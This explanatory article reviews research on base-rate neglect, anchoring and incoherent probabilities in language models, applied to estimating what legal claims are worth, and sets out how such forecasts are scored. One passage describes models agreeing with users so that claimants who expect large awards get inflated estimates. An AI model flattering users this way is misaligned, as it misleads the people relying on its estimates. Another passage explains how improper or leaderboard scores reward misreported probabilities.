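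Word frequency can mislead a model about meaning. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another, and they made more mistakes when word frequency did not point to the right answer. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave each a probability. The average probabilities closely matched how often the states' names appear in a large collection of training text. But populous states are presumably mentioned more often, so the match could come from either the text or the population.

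A better test of base-rate knowledge is to ask about real populations and compare the answers with official data. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, using ten US datasets on subjects such as income, health, debt and crime. A typical question asked how likely it was that a person of a given age had ever used marijuana. On their scale, 100 means answers statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 means answers no better than an uninformed guess. When asked for probabilities directly, the best open models averaged 41 on questions that gave one fact about a person and 33 on those that gave two to five.

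OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder questions, but worse than a baseline that gave everyone the true overall rate, whatever their age, sex or income. The baseline scored 46, though it had an advantage because the researchers supplied that rate, while the models had to estimate it. The result still implies that the models' errors about base rates outweighed any accuracy in their estimates of differences between groups.

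Published statistics may have helped a little. Detailed official tables are available online for three of the four datasets on which models did best, although a check for memorised answers found no link with performance. GPT-4.1 retried 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, this time with web access, and scored zero on all of them again. Stronger models have since appeared, and they may know more or search better. The study shows that a model can have distorted base rates on subjects that governments document thoroughly, but it doesn't show that selective reporting distorted them, because a model could also have learned too little from accurate text.

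### Other causes of inflated estimates

A model's estimate may be far too high for reasons unrelated to press coverage. Models process numbers as tokens, the short pieces into which they divide text. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training does not penalise errors in proportion to the money involved, so a model is not taught directly that being wrong by €500,000 is a hundred times as bad as being wrong by €5,000. Confusing units can also cause large errors. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a test of numerical estimates, excluded one small model because its mistakes with units made its average error orders of magnitude larger than that of the others.

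A model may also add up harms that a court would consider together. Pu and colleagues asked models to predict what the European Court of Human Rights would award for suffering and other non-financial harm. In one case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, or €5,000 each, but the court awarded €12,500 in total. In another, with 195 applicants, it predicted €1.5 million and the court awarded €7,500. The amount per person might have been reasonable for someone suing alone, so the error came from multiplying it. A chatbot could make the same mistake with an injury claim by adding separate sums for pain, anxiety and loss of enjoyment when a jury would award one amount for all of them.

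Even if a model's estimate of the distribution is exactly right, giving a claimant the mean can mislead them. In the lognormal example, the mean is three times the typical award.

The user's wording may introduce further errors, because a figure in the question can act as an anchor, pulling the estimate towards it. Pu and colleagues withheld the amounts that applicants had requested partly for this reason. Such figures are not always harmful, since two AI agents made errors about half as large when they received those amounts along with the court's reasoning on compensation. In that court, the amount requested can serve as a practical ceiling on the award. A friend's $2 million settlement, if a chatbot user mentions it, has no such connection to the user's case.

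A leading question can have a similar effect even if it contains no number. Scholten and colleagues imagine a country where twice as much has been written, both good and bad, about the governing party as about the opposition. A model would produce more arguments for the governing party if asked about the parties' advantages, and more against it if asked about their disadvantages. Similarly, a model asked "What makes my case strong?" could draw mainly on accounts of successful claims. Its answer stays in the conversation and influences later replies, including any estimate of what the case is worth.

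Finally, a model's tendency to agree with users may distort its estimates. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer to hear that they have a good case. Scholten and colleagues argue that a model tends to supply evidence for the user's view and neglect the alternative, so that the user's messages and the model's answers confirm each other. A claimant who expects a large award would then get a high estimate, and one who expects to lose would get a low one. Selective reporting of large verdicts would not produce that low estimate.

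## Controlled experiments on how models use base rates

A chatbot's estimate may be too high for any of these reasons, and experiments can separate some of them. Researchers write a short invented case, called a vignette, then change one detail, such as the stated base rate, and measure how much the model's answer changes. They can do this without knowing how any real case ended.

### The mammogram problem

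In one of the best-known base-rate problems, the solver must use the share of women who have breast cancer and the accuracy of a mammogram to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have the disease. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave this problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023 and again in August, when they added GPT-4. ChatGPT-3.5 was right in March and wrong in August. In March, Bard gave the share of women with cancer as its answer, but in August it answered correctly. GPT-4 was right on its only attempt.

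A correct answer to such a famous problem is weak evidence of reasoning, because textbooks and websites print the problem with its solution and a model may have memorised both. Talboy and Fuller therefore removed the numbers and still asked for a numerical answer. The two GPT models gave 10%, which matched the share of women with cancer, and Bard gave 80%, which matched the share of cancers the test detects. Talboy and Fuller counted 7.7% as correct, though it is hard to see how anyone could calculate that without the numbers. Still, each model gave a single input to the calculation instead of combining several.

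Talboy and Fuller also described "Steve", who was shy and helpful, and asked which of five occupations he was likely to have. All three models chose librarian. They considered the five equally likely because the question gave no base rates, but some occupations employ far more people than others, and a good forecaster would use what it knew about those differences. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot what a claim is worth, a base rate exists even though the user hasn't stated it.

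### A stated base rate and a vivid description

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, ran three experiments, each giving models less information than the one before. The first used textbook-style questions that supplied every number. One question kept the numbers of the cab problem but asked about an attacker's height instead of a cab's colour. Five leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, gave the correct probability, about 41%, in 96% of attempts. Small or outdated models did so in 11%.

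Because the numbers were unchanged, a model could have recalled the answer. The leading models scored only 39% on a version with two witnesses who contradicted each other. However, the answer key for that version also lists 41%, which ignores the second witness. If the witnesses err independently and the second is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives 23%. Li and Rui may therefore have marked some correct answers wrong.

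Their next experiment adapted Kahneman and Tversky's engineers-and-lawyers problem. They told the model that psychologists had written sketches of 75 computer science professors and 25 humanities professors, or the reverse. They then gave it a sketch of "Jason" and asked for the probability that he was one of the computer scientists.

The design works even though nobody knows exactly how much such a sketch should count as evidence. If the sketch has likelihood ratio *L*, the odds that Jason is a computer scientist should be 3 × *L* in one version and ⅓ × *L* in the other. Dividing the first by the second gives 9, whatever *L* is. A ratio of 1 in a model's answers would mean that the base rate had no effect. Li and Rui gave each model each version 300 times and averaged the answers.

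| Sketch of Jason | GPT-4o, 75% computer scientists | GPT-4o, 25% computer scientists | GPT-4o's ratio of odds | Ratios across six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 75% | 25% | 9 | 3 to 9 |
| Typical computer scientist | 78% | 74% | 1.25 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Typical humanities professor | 24% | 24% | 1.04 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

When the sketch said only that Jason was married, able and well liked, most models correctly relied on the base rate. They did better than people, whose average answers to similar questions were 63% and 43%. But when the sketch said that Jason enjoyed coding and mathematical puzzles, the base rate had almost no effect on the models' answers. This is base-rate neglect in the strict sense, because the prompt stated the base rate.

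GPT-4o largely stopped neglecting base rates when Li and Rui asked it to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it. Its answers for the typical computer scientist became 95% and 67%, an odds ratio of about 10. So GPT-4o could apply Bayes' rule, but often did so only when the question sounded like an exercise. A person describing a car crash is unlikely to phrase the question that way.

### When nobody supplies the base rate

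Li and Rui's last experiment is the most relevant to legal and financial estimates because it gave the models no numbers. Li and Rui described "Adam", a quiet graduate student who liked plants, puzzles and animals, and asked five models how likely he was to be studying agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. In separate conversations, they asked what share of US graduate students were in each field and how closely Adam resembled a typical student in that field.

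GPT-4o estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science. After reading a description of Adam, it estimated a 44% to 70% chance that he was in that field, depending on which other fields the question mentioned. It gave about a 10% chance that he was in business, a field it had estimated to be several times larger. Across the five models, the correlation between these probabilities and how closely Adam was judged to resemble students in each field was between 0.90 and 0.98, similar to the 0.97 that Kahneman and Tversky found for Tom W.

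A love of animals is some evidence that a student studies agriculture, so some increase in the probability was justified. But to raise it from 4% to 62%, the sketch would have to fit students of agriculture about 40 times as often as other students. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o for the likelihoods directly, its answers implied a ratio close to one. The model's answers were therefore inconsistent, though the size of the error is uncertain because the question was awkward and a ratio that low is hard to believe.

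More explicit instructions helped less than they had with Jason. Li and Rui tried four, and GPT-4o kept relying on resemblance even when an instruction named Bayes' rule. It worked through the calculation only when told to estimate the base rate and the two likelihoods and then combine them. Its estimates for agriculture then fell to between 26% and 42%. But the base rate it used varied between 10% and 30%, although it had estimated 2% to 4% when asked for that figure alone.

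Li and Rui concluded that models struggle to recall base rates from memory. But GPT-4o could produce a lower figure in a separate conversation, so Adam's description may instead have influenced a number that should not have depended on it.

Models are prone to the same error on legal and financial questions, because users usually describe their own case and leave the model to find the base rate. Suppose 4% of some type of claim succeed, and the claimant has evidence five times as common among winners as among losers. The chance of winning is then about 17%. A model that starts from 20% instead of 4% will arrive at about 56%, even if it makes no other mistake. Users can guard against this by asking for the base rate in a new conversation, before describing the case, and then including it with their question. Li and Rui also recommend putting base rates in prompts, although this works only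 if the figure is accurate.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a similar set of separate questions. The model is told about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and estimates how likely each is to be the doctor. It estimates this again after being told that one of them recently performed surgery, and then estimates what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. Bayes' rule links these answers, so researchers can check whether the model's updated estimate follows from its other answers.

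Li and Rui suggest that models learn to apply Bayes' rule from worked mathematics problems. They also think models may learn to favour resemblance when developers train them on people's choices between pairs of replies, because that training rewards attention to whatever distinguishes one reply from the other. They did not test either idea.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

The instability in Adam's case raises the question of whether models have consistent beliefs about probabilities at all. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two GPT and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then checked the answers against rules such as

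P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B).

The left side tended to come out too large. Sums with equal numbers of terms on each side stayed close to balance, which suggests that the models were shifting individual probabilities in a regular way. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation from research on people, in which the forecaster combines a small mental sample with a prior centred on 50%. The average answer is then

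(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β),

where θ is the underlying belief, *N* the size of the sample and β the strength of the prior. With *N* = 10 and β = 1, chosen here for illustration, a belief of 2% becomes an answer of 10%, and 98% becomes 90%. A model with this habit would overstate the chance of a multimillion-dollar award even if it had never read a news story about one.

Larger models were more coherent, though none was fully so. Newer models appear to be more coherent still. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked four models about three outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur. Even when Jhang asked about each outcome separately, the three probabilities added up to 100.3% on average. Jhang also cites a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5 rated a combination of events likelier than one of its parts in 18.8% of judgments, compared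 with 58.5% for people.

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. If a model gives a claim a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, those probabilities are coherent even if only 20% of such claims succeed.

### Tests on models from 2026

Current models have little trouble with base rates stated as plain numbers. Jhang wrote new scenarios, so that models probably couldn't recall the answers, and set the base rate at 1%, 10% or 30%. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open model Qwen3-8B. Their answers changed with the base rate almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and their errors were small.

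Some models did much worse when Jhang put the same kind of numbers into a story. gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, missed the correct probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average. Four models that Jhang ran without such reasoning missed by 11 to 26 points on average. Most of these questions used unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, so the averages don't represent normal use. But Qwen3-8B also did badly on the ordinary percentage scale, where 44% of its answers matched a percentage from the story.

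These results suggest that a current reasoning model would probably not ignore a base rate that a user had clearly stated. However, Jhang's problems supplied the base rate, so they do not test the hardest part of Adam's case, where the model had to provide the figure itself.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making another and averaging the two. To test whether models benefit in a similar way, Jhang asked them for either one number or five estimates with weights that add up to one. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and judged how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one number, and its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

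The method did not reliably help. Jhang specified 45 statistical tests in advance, covering several kinds of bias. Only one showed an effect clearly larger than the study's threshold for practical importance. In that test, giving five estimates made gpt-oss-120b about 11 percentage points worse at confirming an outcome already reported in the prompt.

Jhang then compared four ways of asking questions, using four models. Some questions required Bayes' rule. Others described two groups by their success rates or their failure rates and asked for the overall success rate, which should be the same either way. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

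| Way of asking | Bayes' rule questions | Success or failure wording |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Short step-by-step calculation | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking models for five weighted estimates doubled the error on the Bayes' rule questions. It reduced the error on the questions about wording, but most of that gain came from a single model, Google's Gemma. Requesting the weights raised the error on the Bayes' rule questions by 2.75 points, while using or ignoring them afterward changed it by only 0.05.

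Asking for a step-by-step calculation worked best on both kinds of question, so it is probably the better request when the user can supply the numbers. Legal chatbot users rarely can, and in Adam's case a careful calculation started from an inflated base rate.

### Debiasing instructions and steering

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues gave instructions meant to reduce bias to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, none of which is a reasoning model. The instructions made the models much less likely to favour whichever option came first in a list, but lowered their accuracy on questions of judgment by 4.4%. Those questions cover anchoring, sunk costs and preference for the status quo as well as base rates, so the figure may not hold for base rates alone.

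Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals. They compared the signals produced by prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with those produced by prompts that discouraged it. They then subtracted a multiple of the average difference from the model's signals as it processed new questions. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama kept nearly all its other abilities, but Qwen's scores on general tests fell by 19 percentage points when they steered it against judgment biases.

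The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because steering in random directions also reduced biased answers, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. The method also looks unsuitable for correcting base-rate neglect. The prompt meant to discourage judgment biases included the statement that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance." A reference class consists of such examples, so a model steered this way might rely on base rates even less.

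### Vignettes about money and law

Financial experiments have found a related error in forecasting. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 a chart of 40 past values and asked for the next ones. Each value depended partly on the one before and partly on chance:

*x*ₜ = μ + ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here μ is a constant, ε is a random shock, and ρ measures how strongly each value depends on the one before. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made forecasts that implied too high a ρ, while larger models came closer to the true value.

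Overestimating ρ is much like using too high an *r* in Kahneman and Tversky's correction. For the fund with a class average of 7% and an intuitive guess of 25%, the forecast rises from 10.6% to 17.8% if *r* is 0.6 instead of 0.2. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational. Adding further useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

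Other experiments test whether a stated figure acts as an anchor. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote the judgment questions that *CogBias* later used. In one, a manager must decide what share of a budget to spend on a promotion. The anchored version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than a given figure, such as 87%. Such a question has no correct answer, so researchers can tell whether the figure changed the model's choice but not whether it made the choice worse.

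Jhang asked models 50 questions with known answers and gave them a number that was either 1.5 times the correct answer or the correct answer divided by 1.5. Jhang told the models that the number came from an unrelated random generator. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, and Qwen3-8B's estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high with the high number as with the low one, so the model followed the irrelevant number almost completely. Asking for five estimates reduced the gap between the two conditions to about 32%. For gpt-oss-120b, the same request increased the gap from about 3% to 17%.

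Random numbers used as anchors had little effect on estimates by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions, which makes an anchor less likely to affect its estimates. An undecided claim has no known answer, so the finding may not apply to estimates of its outcome.

Other evidence on stronger models is mixed. Jhang cites two 2025 studies, one using simulated price negotiations, in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier work by Lou and Sun, who found that GPT models differed in susceptibility and that changing the prompt had limited effect. According to Jhang, the stronger GPT models in that work remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchoring figure.

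As the human rights awards showed, a stated figure can also be useful evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that the anchors in earlier estimation tests carried some information, so it uses random ones. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a plaintiff who states claims and remedies clearly can help a simulated judge, but notes that demands can also act as anchors. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary only the amount demanded.

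The order of information may also affect a model's estimates. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors in controversial criminal cases, and their early impressions tended to persist. A chatbot that is given only the claimant's side might likewise be slow to revise a favourable first estimate, although deciding guilt is a different task from estimating damages.

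### From invented cases to real claims

Researchers can hold the rest of a vignette constant, so they can be fairly sure that a change in the wording or the stated base rate caused the change in the answer. These experiments don't show how far a model's estimates miss in real cases, because that also depends on the base rates the model has learned and on how informative the details of real claims are. A model that solved all of Jhang's problems could still overvalue a whiplash claim tenfold, and one that ignored the stated proportions in Jason's case could still estimate car-crash settlements well if it had learned roughly what they pay.

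None of the base-rate experiments above had models estimate what a civil claim was worth. A more direct test would give models descriptions of real claims whose outcomes are known, both with and without the win rate and median award for that type of case. Researchers could then measure how much the base rate changed the estimates and whether it brought them closer to what the claimants received.

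## How forecasts are scored against real outcomes

To measure how inaccurate a model's estimates are, researchers need real claims with known outcomes, a fixed set of questions and a formula for scoring the answers. Some common choices of claims, questions or formula would fail to detect an inflated estimate, and a few would give it a better score.

### Choosing the cases

The reference class should fit the person asking. Most injury claims never reach a jury, so a fair test would follow every injury claim filed in a given place and period to its end. News stories are a particularly bad source of cases. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that questions written from news reports favour events that happened over those that unsurprisingly did not. If a test of legal estimates drew its cases from the press, a model that had learned the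 same skewed picture of the courts would look accurate.

Test cases should end after the model's training cutoff, so that the model cannot have read the result, but this creates a selection problem. If researchers take claims filed in January and test a model on those that ended by December, the sample will be mostly quick settlements and dismissals. They could instead use claims already pending at the cutoff, which will finish sooner, but slow cases are over-represented among them.

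Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in general forecasting. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have reached that age until 2026, so a forecaster who knew only that the question was being graded in 2025 could infer that the answer was no. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another could be inferred this way. The proposed remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the grading date. For lawsuits, that means choosing claims by filing date, waiting until nearly all have closed, and reporting how many have not.

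Claims that paid nothing must stay in the test, since without them it only measures how well a model predicts what winners receive. Pu and colleagues kept zero awards in their human rights test whenever the judgment gave an accepted legal reason for them, and these made up a third of the test cases. Settlements are harder to score because the amounts are usually secret. Researchers shouldn't count an unknown settlement as zero, but leaving it out biases the test towards cases that went to judgment. They can still score the model's probability that a claim will settle, and they should report what share of the amounts is missing.

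### What to ask the model

If a model answers with a single figure, such as "$50,000", readers can't tell whether that is the average, the typical result or a good result, or how uncertain the estimate is. It is better to ask for the probability of recovering nothing and for several quantiles, which are amounts that a stated share of outcomes should fall below. The 50% quantile is the median, and nine in ten similar claims should bring no more than the 90% quantile.

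*OpenEstimate* goes further by having models choose a whole probability distribution and set its parameters. Its questions concern averages for groups defined by randomly chosen filters, such as the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. These averages can be calculated from a database but are unlikely to have been published, so a model has to estimate them. However, the distribution describes the model's uncertainty about a group average, which is usually much narrower than the spread of results among the group's members that an investor choosing one start-up needs to know.

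Researchers must also decide which expression of a model's uncertainty to score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model assigns internally to words, the confidence it states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. A claimant sees only the text of the reply, so stated confidence matters most here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked at reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

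### Scoring a probability

The usual score for yes-or-no outcomes is the Brier score,

BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the stated probability for case *i*, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of cases. Zero is perfect. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define this as a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states its true belief. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose a lawyer believes that a claim has probability *q* of winning but says *p*. The lawyer's expected penalty is

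*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the lawyer's forecast, and the squared gap is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating the probability therefore worsens the lawyer's score on average.

Some reasonable-looking scores reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believed the probability was *q* would expect a penalty of *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). A lawyer who believed that a claim had a 20% chance would then minimize the expected penalty by saying 0%. Training a model on such a score would teach it to give probabilities near 0% or 100% even when the outcome is uncertain.

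A forecaster who cares more about winning than about the average penalty can still game a proper score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions that all depend on one election. A forecaster who picks one winner and answers every question accordingly has an even chance of an excellent score, and is therefore more likely to top a leaderboard than a calibrated rival. Forecasts of many funds' returns for the same year have the same weakness, because a rise or fall in the market moves most of those returns together.

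### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. The Murphy decomposition separates them. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into a group *k*, and write *n*ₖ for its size, *p*ₖ for the probability, *ō*ₖ for how often the event happened in the group, and *ō* for how often it happened overall. Then

BS = REL − RES + UNC

REL = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *ō*ₖ)²
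RES = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*ō*ₖ − *ō*)²
UNC = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

REL (reliability) measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. RES (resolution) is higher when the forecaster sorts cases into groups whose outcomes differ. UNC is the uncertainty in the outcomes, which no forecaster can change.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is a simpler and very common measure:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*p*ₖ − *ō*ₖ|

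Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. In practice, researchers group nearby probabilities into bins and use each bin's average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the result depends on how the bins are drawn, and that a forecaster can push the error towards zero by always predicting the overall rate.

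The earlier example of 100 claims, 20 of them successful, shows how the measures differ. Of the 36 claims with a witness, 12 succeeded, as did 8 of the other 64. The forecaster in the last row assumes a base rate of 50% but otherwise applies Bayes' rule correctly.

| Forecaster | Says with witness | Says without | REL | RES | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
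| Uses base rate and witness | 33% | 12.5% | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Neglects the base rate | 67% | 36% | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.273 | 0.226 |

The forecaster who neglects the base rate separates strong claims from weak ones exactly as well as the best forecaster, but scores far worse than one who ignores the evidence. ECE detects that fault, but it gives the best forecaster and the one who ignores the evidence the same perfect score, although only the best forecaster's estimate is useful to a client with a witness. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.01 because this evidence is weak. Small differences in Brier scores can therefore matter, and researchers need many cases to measure them.

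### The base-rate baseline

The first row of the table is the base-rate baseline, a forecast that gives every case the same rate and ignores its details. If a model can't beat this baseline, reading the case has not made its forecasts more accurate than the base rate alone. A raw Brier score doesn't show whether a model beats the baseline, because the baseline's own score varies with the base rate. A score of 0.18 is better than the baseline where half of claims succeed, since the baseline there scores 0.25, but worse where 20% succeed and the baseline scores 0.16. One common way to report the comparison is a skill score, 1 − BS/BS(baseline), which is zero for a model that matches the baseline and negative for one that does worse.

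Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, test models on questions from the betting site Polymarket and take the baseline's rate from the test questions themselves. A real forecaster couldn't have known that rate in advance, so their baseline is slightly stronger than it should be. Pu and colleagues take their median from earlier judgments. This is fairer, but the median can go out of date if the mix of cases changes. Reporting both baselines would be reasonable. For legal claims, a baseline for the particular type of case is harder to beat than an overall one, and closer to what a competent lawyer would start from.

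To compare two models, Li and colleagues take the questions that both answered, subtract one model's squared error from the other's on each question, and average the differences. This prevents one model from looking better only because it was asked easier questions. They then resample the questions many times to see whether the average difference could be due to chance.

### When the test has the wrong success rate

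Researchers often build a test with equal numbers of wins and losses, or have to use cases in which wins are more common than in real life. They can correct a forecast for this with Bayes' rule. If only the base rate differs, one can take out the old prior odds and put in the new ones:

real odds = test odds × [*π*/(1 − *π*)] ÷ [*β*/(1 − *β*)]

Here *π* is the real success rate and *β* is the success rate in the test. Suppose a model is calibrated on a test where half the claims win, and it gives a claim a 60% chance of winning, or odds of 1.5. If only 20% of such claims really win, the corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or a 27% chance.

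The formula also shows that balanced tests, in which half the claims win, can hide base-rate neglect. On such a test, a witness who doubles the odds of winning does imply a two-in-three chance, so a forecaster who neglected the base rate would be perfectly calibrated. The same forecaster would mislead nearly everyone who asked about a real claim, because the base rate for real claims is not one-half.

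The correction works only if two conditions hold. First, wins in the test must resemble other wins, and losses must resemble other losses. Tried cases probably don't meet this condition, because the parties settle or drop many of the clearest ones. Second, the forecast must be based on the test's success rate. If a model already started from the 20% base rate, correcting its forecast would count that rate twice. Comparing the average forecast with both rates gives a rough check of which one the model used.

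### Scoring an amount

Suppose ten claims end with awards of 0, 0, 0, 5, 8, 10, 12, 20, 45 and 400 thousand dollars. The median award is $9,000 and the mean is $50,000. The simplest score is mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the award. The table shows this error, in thousands of dollars, for four forecasters who each give the same estimate for every claim.

| Constant guess | Mean absolute error | Average of guess minus award | Guesses too high | Error on the three zeros | Error on awards of 5 to 45 | Error on the award of 400 |
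|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | −50.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 16.7 | 400 |
| 9 | 47.4 | −41.0 | 5 of 10 | 9 | 9.3 | 391 |
| 17.5 | 50.0 | −32.5 | 7 of 10 | 17.5 | 10.8 | 382.5 |
| 50 | 70.0 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 50 | 33.3 | 350 |

Always guessing the median (9) gives a lower absolute error than always guessing the mean (50), 47.4 compared with 70. Absolute error is always smallest at the median, but squared error is smallest at the mean, so scoring by squared error would reverse the ranking. Neither guess is wrong in itself, since the mean suits an investor in many claims and the median suits a single claimant.

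*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) showed that scores can be badly misleading when forecasters don't know how they will be scored. In a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, a "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true mean each day. A "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist won when errors were measured as a percentage of the forecast. Gneiting concluded that evaluators must either announce the scoring method beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile. A researcher who only asks a model "What is my claim worth?" does neither, and scoring the replies by absolute error may then penalise the model for correctly stating the mean.

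Mean absolute error also doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. Always guessing 0 and always guessing 17.5 both score 50.0, even though 0 means every claimant gets nothing and 17.5 is nearly twice the typical award. The worry about language models is that their estimates are too high, which can't be tested by measuring only the size of the errors.

Evaluators need to report the direction of error both as an average and as the share of forecasts that were too high, because the two measures can disagree. The guess of 50 has an average error of zero, but it is too high for nine claimants out of ten, including six who won something. When awards are heavy-tailed, a forecast can therefore have an average error near zero and still mislead almost every claimant.

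One award also accounts for 82% of the total error of the forecaster who always guesses 9. Researchers should report errors by size band, as Pu and colleagues do, to show performance on ordinary claims. But the bands have to be read together, because in the top band the guess of 50 looks better than the guess of 9, and always guessing 400 would look perfect. To avoid rewarding inflated estimates, researchers can also group cases by the model's estimate and check what claimants received when that estimate was, for instance, $200,000. This is closer to the position of the user, who knows the estimate but not the outcome.

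Percentage errors reduce the influence of one huge award, but they cannot be calculated when the award is zero. They also favour low guesses, since an estimate can be at most 100% too low but any percentage too high. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) adds that they encourage forecasters to report neither the median nor the mean. It defends giving larger quantities more weight, because predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than predicting two when four occur. That argument is weaker for claims, because an error of $2,000 may matter a great deal to a claimant with $4,000 of medical bills.

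### Scoring ranges and whole distributions

The first check on a range is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it:

coverage = (number of cases with *L*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ *U*ᵢ) / *N*

Coverage is the share of awards *y*ᵢ that fall within their forecast ranges, from *L*ᵢ to *U*ᵢ. For 80% ranges it should be about 80%, but it can be higher when many awards are zero. In the ten-award example, the 10% quantile is zero and no award can fall below it, so a correct range from the 10% to the 90% quantile contains nine of the ten awards. Checking each quantile separately is safer. Forecasters can also easily inflate coverage by giving very wide ranges, since a range from zero to a billion dollars contains every award.

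The pinball loss scores a single quantile. In the form given by *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024), the loss for an estimate *x* of the quantile at level *τ*, when the outcome is *y*, amounts to

*τ*(*y* − *x*) if the outcome is above the estimate
(1 − *τ*)(*x* − *y*) if it is below or equal

For the 90% quantile, the loss is the gap between the award and the estimate, multiplied by 0.9 if the award is higher and by 0.1 if it is lower. If the award is $45,000, an estimate of $20,000 has a loss of $22,500 and an estimate of $70,000 has a loss of $2,500. This asymmetry gives the forecaster a reason to name a figure that only one award in ten will exceed. At *τ* = 0.5 the two weights are equal and the loss is half the absolute error, which also shows why absolute error favours the median.

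Researchers can learn little about high quantiles from a small test. With the ten awards, every estimate of the 90% quantile between 45 and 400 has the same average pinball loss, 35. They would need hundreds of claims to find out whether a model's "good result" should be $50,000 or $350,000.

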